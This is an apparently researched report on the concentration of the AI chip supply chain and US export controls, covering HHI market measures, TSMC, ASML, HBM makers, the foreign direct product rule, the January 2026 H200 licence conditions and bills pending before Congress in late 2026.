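# Compute governance and the concentration of AI chip supply: what market structure means for export controls and the monitoring of large training runs

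## Who makes, sells and rents AI chips, and how concentration is measured

Compute governance uses control over computing power, or compute, to influence who can build advanced AI systems and under what conditions. Developers train and run these systems in data centres that hold thousands of AI chips (also called accelerators), which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of AI. A government could also try to govern AI through data or software, but people can copy both at almost no cost. Chips are physical goods that often sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, and very few companies can make the best ones.

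Governments have based several policies on that scarcity. The United States restricts exports of the most capable chips, chiefly to China. Other rules, some in force and some only proposed, require cloud companies to check who their customers are or developers to report very large training runs. How well these policies work depends on how many firms sell chips, which countries' laws bind those firms, and who owns the chips after they are sold.

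### From lithography machine to rented server

Nvidia's H100 is a useful example because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much AI hardware exists. Nvidia, an American company, designs the H100 but owns no factory that could make it. Three firms dominate the market for the design software its engineers use: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, owned by the German group Siemens. Nvidia sends the finished design to TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing.

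TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. TSMC manufactures recent Nvidia chips with processes tailored to Nvidia's designs (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

The H100 needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Without it, data would arrive too slowly and a processor this fast would sit idle much of the time. Nvidia began using HBM in data-centre chips in 2016. Its three suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. TSMC then joins the memory and the processor into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC calls its version CoWoS.

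After packaging, companies such as Dell and Supermicro mount the chips in servers, typically eight H100s to a machine. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon install the servers in data centres and rent them out, giving customers remote access to the chips. The leading AI developers depend on this access. OpenAI and Anthropic acquire almost all of their compute from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nvidia's own cloud service also runs mostly on rented chips, which Nvidia sold to other companies and then rented back, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales estimates.

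Google designs the overall architecture of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the main alternative to Nvidia's chips. Broadcom, an American chip company, turns that architecture into a physical design, places the manufacturing orders with TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components explains that Amazon develops its Trainium chips in its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, with help from outside design firms such as Marvell and Alchip. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all draw on the same global pool of advanced logic, HBM and CoWoS capacity, and the dataset tracks how much each consumes. A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to TPUs therefore still relies on TSMC and the HBM makers.

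Steps like these are chokepoints because buyers cannot do without them and few suppliers can perform them. For governance, the possibility that a supplier will refuse to sell matters more than the price it can charge. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a paper by an economist at the State University of New York, puts this formally. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's unit cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent, so even a steep price rise has little effect when θ is small.

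An H100 carries 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that HBM generally costs $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so the memory costs roughly $800 to $1,600 in a chip that has sold for about $25,000. If the cost of the memory doubled and the seller passed on the full increase, the chip's price would rise by 3 to 6 per cent, but without the memory the chip could not be made at all.

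### Measuring a chip: FLOP and total processing performance

The basic unit of AI computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. The speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can perform per second.

A developer that ran 10,000 H100s for 90 days at an assumed 40 per cent of their peak speed would use roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That total is each chip's peak of about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, multiplied by 10,000 chips, 0.4 and the 7.8 million seconds in 90 days. Laws that apply above a compute threshold refer to totals of this kind.

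US export controls apply to chips, so they need a measure of the chip. They use total processing performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers involved. For the H100:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or roughly 15,800.

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes because chips can process shorter, less precise numbers faster. The H100 performs about half as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, and half the speed times twice the length gives the same TPP. Peak speed usually scales this way, as Epoch AI notes, so the choice of number format usually makes little difference to TPP. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips values that are zero, but TPP uses the ordinary, dense figure.

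Because chips differ so much in speed, Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Both TPP and H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical performance without accounting for memory, an omission that probably matters more each year. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double. A chip with a modest TPP and very good memory can perform better than its rating suggests, particularly when running finished models. Epoch AI considers its H100-equivalent conversions most accurate for training,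 where raw arithmetic is more often the bottleneck.

### Measuring a market: the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

A market is concentrated when one or a few suppliers make most of the sales and buyers cannot easily replace them, and commoditized when many suppliers sell interchangeable products, so that losing one matters little. Analysts usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares. With shares in per cent, a market with a single supplier has the maximum HHI, 100² = 10,000.

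HBM is a good concentrated example. Akimitsu reports that the largest supplier has about 57 per cent, that three firms hold the whole market, and that the HHI is 4,174. Shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent reproduce this exactly:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174.

The leading firm alone contributes more than three quarters of the total because squaring gives large shares more weight. If 50 suppliers of identical screws each held 2 per cent of their market, each would contribute 4 points and the HHI would be 200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, which is 50 for the screws and about 2.4 for HBM. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

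Akimitsu applies the index to the whole supply chain behind AI. The table sets those results beside the firms and countries at each step.

| Step | Main firms and home countries | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
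| Design tools | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 92% (Taiwan) | no figure |
| AI chips | Nvidia (US) | 86% | no figure |

Concentration rises along the supply chain from the user towards the machinery, and this pattern extends to raw materials. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, which gives an HHI of 9,804 by country.

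This is a single-author preprint, and some of its figures are more reliable than others. The lithography figure is hard to dispute, since there is only one supplier. The packaging figure is more doubtful because it measures TSMC's share of CoWoS, which is TSMC's own product name, and defining the market that way nearly guarantees a high share. Intel offers a competing technique. Akimitsu argues that each market ends where substitution becomes hard. That is the right principle, but whether CoWoS is hard to substitute is an empirical question, and the answer may change as rivals improve.

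The cloud concentration score of 1,410 is based on revenue from cloud infrastructure services, which Akimitsu acknowledges is a proxy for installed computing capacity. Those services include storage and ordinary web hosting, so the score is a poor guide to how many companies could rent out ten thousand AI chips next month.

A high HHI also does not prove market power, as Akimitsu concedes, following the economist Carl Shapiro. A firm may hold a large share because its product is better, and it may still be unable to raise prices if new firms can enter easily or its customers are powerful. Nvidia's customers include some of the richest companies in the world, and several of them also design their own chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates points out that cloud companies' share of Nvidia's sales is important enough for Nvidia to disclose it frequently to investors.

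The HHI can also classify a market as unconcentrated when it is far from commoditized. The definitions of concentrated and commoditized markets both involve how easily buyers can switch, which the formula doesn't measure. Ten chip designers with 10 per cent each would produce an HHI of 1,000, well below the threshold. But if each required its own software, a developer who had spent years writing code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming framework, would still find it slow and expensive to leave.

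### Who designs the chips

Akimitsu gives the leading firm's 86 per cent share but no HHI for AI chips. A rough HHI can be calculated from estimates of computing power. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a sponsored infographic, gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents. The shares and squared shares below are calculated from its figures.

| Designer | Shipments, Q4 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share | Share squared |
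|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | 4,290 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 467 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 9 |

The squared shares add up to about 4,800, roughly what two firms of equal size would produce. The market is therefore highly concentrated, though less so than packaging or lithography. The total covers only these five designers. It leaves out smaller Chinese firms and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, in much smaller numbers than Google and Amazon do. Epoch AI finds a similar split in the world's total compute, with Nvidia above 60 per cent and Google and Amazon making up much of the rest.

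Akimitsu reports a higher share for Nvidia, 86 per cent, and attributes it to analyst estimates without specifying whether they count revenue, chips or computing power. The figure may cover only chips that outsiders can readily buy, since Nvidia's share of the table rises to 89 per cent when Google's and Amazon's chips are excluded. Or it may be a share of revenue, which would also favour Nvidia.

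Measuring market share by revenue favours Nvidia because its margins are higher. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, from the generation after the H100, costs about $6,400 to produce. At Nvidia's gross margin of around 75 per cent, that implies a price of about $25,600. Epoch AI's *Changelog* assumes that Broadcom's margin on TPUs has been 50 to 65 per cent in recent years, so a TPU with the same production cost would bring in between $12,800 and $18,300. Two chips that cost the same to make can therefore differ in revenue by a factor of up to two, even before accounting for speed.

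Broadcom also earns revenue from TPUs. When Google installs a TPU in its own data centre, Google makes no sale, so a ranking by chip revenue can miss the TPU or credit it to a different company. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. That total covers more than TPUs, because Broadcom has several customers for custom chips and also sells networking equipment.

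Prices per unit of compute vary within a single firm's range too. In 2024 the H20, a version of Nvidia's chip cut down for the Chinese market, sold for around $12,000, while an H100 or H200 cost around $28,000. The H20 therefore cost over 40 per cent as much for about 15 per cent of the 8-bit speed. A third way to measure market share is to count cards, which gives weak and strong cards equal weight. The market research firm IDC put Nvidia at 55 per cent of the cards shipped in China in 2025 and Chinese vendors at nearly 41 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

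For compute governance, computing power is usually the right basis for measuring concentration, since a training run needs operations regardless of their price. Revenue is a better guide to how much a company stands to lose from a rule.

On the basis of computing power, the cloud companies' own chips have taken a sizeable bite out of Nvidia's share. Google and Amazon together accounted for about 26 per cent of the compute in the table, and more than four fifths of that was Google's. It is less clear that the bite is still growing. Shipments of TPUs through Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That sounds like a surge. But it is also about twice Google's figure for the end of 2025, three quarters earlier, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has itself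 been doubling every nine months. If the market kept to that trend, Google's share in the third quarter was about where it had been at the end of 2025, somewhere above a fifth. (The comparison mixes two sets of estimates, so it is only good enough to rule out a collapse of Nvidia's position.)

Google is now supplying its chips for data centres that Anthropic is building in New York, Texas and elsewhere, according to sources cited in Oman Observer's *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia's AI Chip Supremacy*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun to ship OpenAI's first chip. Broadcom's chief executive claims that Google's newest TPU matches or surpasses Nvidia's Vera Rubin, but he has a commercial interest in the TPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that AMD and Intel, which make conventional GPUs, have narrowed the performance gap with Nvidia without seriously threatening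 its dominance.

The challengers' shares are the least certain of these figures. Nvidia publishes detailed revenue and has disclosed some shipment totals, while Google does not disclose its TPU volumes. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of the compute in TPUs by 36 per cent after feedback from experts. In March it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. In a quarter like the fourth of 2025, a 36 per cent correction would amount to some 250,000 H100-equivalents, more than AMD's entire shipments. The ranking of Nvidia first and Google second looks safe, but small movements from one quarter to the next may well be noise.

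### Concentrated by firm, by country or by owner

The concentration of AI chips can refer to how many firms sell them, how many countries have legal authority over those firms, or how many companies own the chips already installed. Each can change without the others, and a lot of confusion in debates about compute governance comes from treating them as the same thing.

In the table of designers, concentration is much higher when measured by country than by firm. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are all American, so grouping designers by home country gives the United States 97 per cent, China 3 per cent and an HHI of about 9,400. If Google caught up with Nvidia and the two split their combined share evenly, the index by firm would fall from about 4,800 to 3,900, but the index by country would stay the same. This would matter very little to a government mainly concerned that designers are subject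 to its laws, though it could matter a lot to an official who has been relying on one well-informed seller to help trace chips.

Akimitsu documents a similar split among the developers of frontier models. The HHI by firm was around 490 in 2025, which is very low. It was much higher by country, at about 5,539 in 2026 on provisional data, because nearly all of these developers are American or Chinese.

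The United States is home to the leading chip designers, but ASML, TSMC and the two Korean memory makers, which are further up the supply chain, are based abroad. American competition authorities cannot create a second lithography company in the Netherlands, and Akimitsu argues that this is why governments compete over these upstream steps with export controls and industrial policy.

Chip ownership matters separately from production and sales because owners can rent chips to people who could not buy them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Over the same period, Google and Amazon deployed their own chip designs on a large scale, so ownership became more concentrated even as Nvidia faced some competition. Google is the extreme case because it designs, owns and rents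 out chips.

Whether a more competitive chip market would make governance easier or harder therefore depends on which market and which kind of concentration one means. More sellers could give a refused buyer more alternatives and officials more companies to supervise. But a dominant seller has a lot of revenue to protect and the political means to protect it, and cutting off buyers may itself lead new suppliers to emerge. Export controls might lose no force if the new competitors are American firms that depend on TSMC and the same three memory makers, but they could lose most of it if the competitors are Chinese firms with their own factories and memory.

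## Export controls: how control of a few suppliers becomes control of chips

Nvidia's most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, and many reach their buyers without passing through the United States. American export controls still cover them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces these controls, classifies a chip by its performance and then requires a licence depending on where the chip is going and who owns the buyer. A further rule extends those requirements to foreign factories that use American technology.

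### How a chip comes to need a licence

BIS lists AI chips under the code 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090. Since October 2023, chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more have been in the most tightly controlled category. The H100's TPP is about 15,800, more than three times that threshold. Some chips below the threshold are also in this category because they have high performance for their silicon area. Without this rule, a buyer could get the same total performance from a larger number of small chips, each under the threshold.

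Being on the list doesn't prohibit a sale, but it means that exports to certain destinations need a licence, chiefly China and other countries under a US arms embargo. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to these destinations, citing the risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

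A test based only on destination would be easy to get round, because a Chinese company could have a subsidiary in another country place the order. BIS therefore also looks at headquarters. Since November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to supply a buyer anywhere outside the United States if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. As CM Trade Law, a blog by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out, exporters must trace who ultimately owns their customers, wherever those customers operate. (The 2023 wording did not expressly cover companies that only rented chips, a gap that BIS addressed in its November 2026 rule on remote access.)

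The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricts sales to individually listed companies. A rule extending those restrictions to the companies' affiliates has been on hold since November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it there until 10 January 2027.

How easily an exporter gets a licence depends on the review policy. BIS refuses by default under a presumption of denial but weighs each application under case-by-case review. It can open or close a market by moving a chip from one policy to the other, without changing the list of controlled chips.

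### How American rules reach a factory in Taiwan

Export law ordinarily applies to goods that leave a country's territory. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to chips made abroad if their production relies on specified American technology or software, or if an essential machine in the factory is itself a product of such technology.

TSMC's factories easily meet that description. TSMC's customers design their chips with software from Synopsys and Cadence, and its production lines use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The United States applied the rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and later to AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

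The legal claim has force because TSMC has a lot to lose by ignoring it. The company could face fines and lose access to American machines, spare parts and software, and it could not keep its most advanced lines running for long without them. Most of its largest customers are also American.

These controls work only while no supplier outside the rule can replace the suppliers inside it. Suppose a Chinese factory using only Chinese machines could make chips close to the H100 in large numbers. A buyer that Nvidia had to turn away could order from that factory instead, so the licence requirement would change who made the sale without keeping the compute from the buyer. A new American seller that relied on TSMC would not weaken the controls in this way, since it would need licences too.

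The Bureau of Industry and Security makes some allowance for foreign substitutes in the section of its regulations that covers supercomputers, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The section, as amended by *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), provides for case-by-case review where a foreign-made item performs the same function and falls outside the section's licence requirements. If a Chinese buyer can get an equivalent product elsewhere, refusing the licence mostly costs the American company a sale.

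The rule can also be hard to enforce even where it legally applies. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, uses foreign machines too, so many of its chips may be subject to US controls. But the United States has already cut SMIC off from much of the equipment it wants to buy, which leaves less to threaten it with.

### Why BIS also controls memory, machines and foundries

If BIS controlled only finished chips, a Chinese company could import the components and assemble its own. It could also send a design to a foreign foundry (a company that manufactures chips for others) or buy the machines to manufacture chips at home. BIS has a separate control for each of these routes.

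The United States began controlling exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. Huawei's AI chips, like Nvidia's, need this fast memory, so a shortage of HBM can limit how many Huawei can finish even if SMIC can make enough processors. The foreign direct product rule extends the control to SK Hynix and Samsung.

Foundries have to check who designed the chips they make. They must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS trusts some designers more than others. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a designer can count as "authorized" only if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries friendly to the United States. Israel is in neither group, so Israeli designers need individual approval from BIS.

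BIS tightened these checks in November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to get round some controls by designing chips themselves and having a foreign foundry make them, and the foundry could use its own screening to decide whether it needed a licence. That screening is no longer enough, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The newspaper cites a Financial Times report that Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while waiting for licences.

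Controls on chipmaking equipment aim to limit China's ability to make chips without foreign foundries. ASML has never been allowed to sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. Chinese manufacturers use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. SMIC has managed to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950 with them, but industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* estimate that only about 40 per cent of the chips are usable, compared with the usual 80 per cent. At those rates, SMIC has to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips.

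A ban on finished chips takes effect with the next shipment, but a ban on chipmaking equipment does little about the machines already installed. Its effect grows over years as Chinese factories fail to expand or fall further behind. It also depends heavily on other governments, since ASML is Dutch.

### What the allies have to do

The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports, and the United States cannot always block a sale on its own. During Trump's first term, a Chinese customer was waiting for an extreme-ultraviolet machine that contained too little American content to fall under the controls of the time. According to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter article opposed to new equipment controls, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister instead. The Dutch let the export licence lapse, and the machine never shipped.

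The Netherlands extended its controls to the best DUV machines in 2023, and in September 2024 it took over from the United States the licensing of two older models. Many other DUV machines remain available to Chinese buyers. Chinese buyers' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to one estimate reported by Hindustan Times. For the controls to work, the Dutch would have to restrict more of these models and the maintenance that keeps installed machines productive.

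For American export controls to be effective, Japan also has to restrict its own toolmakers. Tokyo Electron competes with the American company Applied Materials in several kinds of equipment, and Nikon makes DUV lithography machines. Japan placed 23 types of chipmaking equipment under export control in July 2023. If it had not, Chinese factories could have replaced some of the American tools they lost with Japanese ones, and American toolmakers would have lost revenue for little benefit.

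The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung together supply nearly four fifths of the world's HBM, so no export control on memory could work without them. The United States used the foreign direct product rule rather than wait for South Korea to write a matching rule. South Korean cooperation still matters for enforcement, since local officials are much better placed than American ones to notice if memory leaves the country under a false description.

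Taiwan has to make sure TSMC knows whose chips it is making. A customer can conceal its identity with a shell company or understate a chip's performance, but TSMC sees the design files and the orders long before any American official does. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export-control list in June 2025, which gave its authorities grounds to act under Taiwanese law.

One ally's export restrictions achieve much less if another ally fills the order, so each government has a reason to wait for the others. The United States has also weakened its case by approving some chip sales to China while asking Europeans to give up sales of chipmaking machines. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch lawmaker quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), complained that this "doesn't make any sense". His objection has some force, although a government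 could coherently sell a limited number of chips while withholding the machines that would let China make its own.

### From October 2022 to the end of the Diffusion Rule

BIS introduced the first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. They covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower connections, and could sell them to China without a licence.

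In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection-speed test and based the controls on total processing performance (TPP) and performance per area of silicon. The new rules covered the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to pass the old test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a low TPP but very good memory. A seller with enough engineers can design a product to fit just below any fixed performance threshold, as Nvidia did both times.

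The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was far more ambitious. The Biden administration issued it in its last days to control where AI chips went throughout the world. It divided countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen close allies, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could import chips almost freely.
- Most other countries faced quantity limits.
- China and the other arms-embargoed countries remained under a presumption of denial.

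Under the general allocation, a country in the middle tier could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million through 2027, equal to just under 50,000 H100s at 15,832 each. Small orders did not count towards this limit, and companies that met security requirements could obtain larger allowances. Large American cloud companies could build data centers in many countries under a single authorization if they kept most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models.

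Country quotas like these only make sense when supply is concentrated. They depend on nearly every advanced chip coming from a company subject to US export controls, so that adding up licensed exports gives a fair estimate of what each country has. With a large Chinese supplier in the market, a country that had used up its quota could buy more chips from China.

The quotas never took effect. In May 2025, after protests from the industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. That left exporters unsure about older requirements that the rule had moved to a different part of the regulations, including the headquarters test. BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that the test still applied. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including the country limits, but kept the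 worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. That scope would have given the limits their legal reach.

### The terms of the January 2026 licence rule

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS set out the conditions in a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review when the buyer would use them in China or Macau.

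To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP doesn't count memory, and the bandwidth limit partly makes up for that. The table applies both limits to approximate figures from the chipmakers' published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
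| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is less than half a per cent below the TPP ceiling. BIS names it and the H200 as examples, so the agency probably set the ceiling with these two chips in mind.

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That reduction, a factor of about 6.7, is roughly the ratio of the H200's TPP to the H20's. But the H200 still needs a licence, so the gap narrows only if BIS grants licences and the chips arrive.

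An applicant also has to meet conditions on volume, supply, testing and customers.

Total exports of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States. In the rule's introduction, this limit is given in products shipped, but in the regulation itself it is based on aggregate total processing performance (TPP) since the chip first went on sale. For a single chip model, the two measures give the same limit. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers for use in the United States, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

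**American supply.** The applicant must certify that the exports will not delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that production for China will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States.

**Testing.** An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications on American soil before export. The laboratory can test a sample that it chooses from each batch. It must not have a financial interest in any party to the sale.

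The company receiving the chips must describe its know-your-customer checks, which are meant to keep military and other prohibited users from gaining remote access. The applicant must also give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located in, or have a parent company in, China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A recipient that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement before it gives model weights trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application.

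The more generous policy applies only to exports from the United States. A shipment directly from a Taiwanese factory to China still faces a presumption of denial. So does a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, even though it could apply for case-by-case review if the data centre were in Shanghai. This seems backwards if the worry is chips on Chinese soil, but the rule brings every approved chip through American territory, where BIS can have it tested and the government can collect the 25 per cent fee that was part of Trump's plan.

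### Why the volume limits depend on scarce supply

The 50 per cent cap ties Chinese sales to American ones. It also removes much of the incentive to design special chips for China, since a chip with no American sales would have an allowance of zero. But the allowance never shrinks, because sales are counted from the chip's launch. American customers can move on to newer chips while their past purchases of the old one still count towards the export allowance.

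Adding more American sellers would not change the overall ratio. If one company had sold a million eligible chips in the United States, it could export up to 500,000. If two companies had sold 600,000 and 400,000, they could export up to 300,000 and 200,000, the same total. But BIS would have to verify more sales records, and those records would be harder to check for sellers that publish less than Nvidia does.

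AMD's licences suggest that this is a real difficulty. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that BIS approved about 75,000 AMD chips each for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent and for the ride-hailing company DiDi. To export all 225,000 under the cap, AMD would need to have shipped 450,000 of the same model for use in the United States. That is nearly 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times AMD's estimated worldwide shipments in the last quarter of 2025. AMD may have sold that many over the model's lifetime, and it may not ship every chip the licences allow. Still, confirming that the full amount fits under the cap would require detailed sales data.

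Sellers outside American law would be a much bigger problem. The cap limits what Nvidia and AMD can sell to China, but it limits what China can buy only if China has no other suppliers. Companies applied to export 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868. If Chinese suppliers could provide equivalents for the other 2.5 million chips, the cap would determine their market share and have little effect on China's total compute.

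The promise to protect American customers depends on scarcity more directly. When one seller has a waiting list, every chip it sends to China could have gone to an American customer, and the seller can see both sets of orders. With several sellers, one company's exports can delay another company's American customers. AMD could truthfully certify that none of its own customers were waiting, even if Nvidia's customers were waiting for chips that needed the same TSMC production lines. The wording on foundry capacity is broad enough to cover that case, but AMD has no reliable way of knowing who would otherwise have used its share of the capacity, and TSMC, which might know, doesn't sign the certificate.

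The Bureau of Industry and Security intends the condition both to protect American buyers and to prevent China's computing capacity from exceeding that of the United States. If chips became plentiful, no American order would be late, so the condition would be easy to satisfy and would stop limiting exports. American buyers would not need its protection then, but it would also no longer help restrain China's computing capacity.

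So far the limits have hardly affected trade. None of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026. In July a Commerce official told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

BIS can change its licensing policy quickly and without congressional approval, as it did in January. Several members of Congress want to reduce that freedom and have attached their proposals to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The AI Overwatch Act covers chip exports, the Match Act chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act the tracking of chips after export.

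The AI Overwatch Act began as a proposal for congressional review. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025 and compared it to Congress's oversight of arms sales. His committee approved it 42 to 2 the following month. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, that version required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. A joint resolution normally needs the president's signature, so Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to stop a sale the president was determined to allow.

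The bill later gained a direct ban on sales of the most advanced chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the ban in a revised draft as permanent. A few days later, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that it would last at least 18 months and cover Blackwell-generation chips, which include the B200. By that account, the H200 would remain subject to case-by-case review.

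The Match Act would put a deadline on negotiations with allies. The Senate version gives allies 150 days to adopt restrictions comparable to American ones, with a possible 90-day extension. The House version gives them the full 240 days from the start. If allies missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on foreign-made machines, including all of ASML's immersion DUV systems, the more advanced kind of DUV machine.

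The United States has some means of enforcing such a demand. ASML develops and makes light sources for its machines at a subsidiary in San Diego, and it sells to American chipmakers. But forcing ASML to comply would not by itself persuade the Dutch government, which licenses its exports. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in November that his government was working to stop the bill from passing (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Germany and the European Union have also objected. Dutch officials might well enforce an American rule less eagerly than one they had written themselves, and the United States depends on them for both information and licences.

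Earlier versions of the bill would have stopped ASML and other toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China. Negotiators have softened that part, and the latest version lets toolmakers apply for permission.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures in the final defence bill. He was the last lawmaker who needed to agree, according to Eastland. The White House had given technical advice on the proposals without endorsing them. The Dutch prime minister planned to raise the Match Act with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but in early December it had not yet voted on the final text of this one.

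## Customer checks and the reporting of large training runs

A company that can't get a licence to buy AI chips may still be able to rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly up the list of importers of advanced American chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), data centres in the region were selling much of the computing power from these chips to customers in China.

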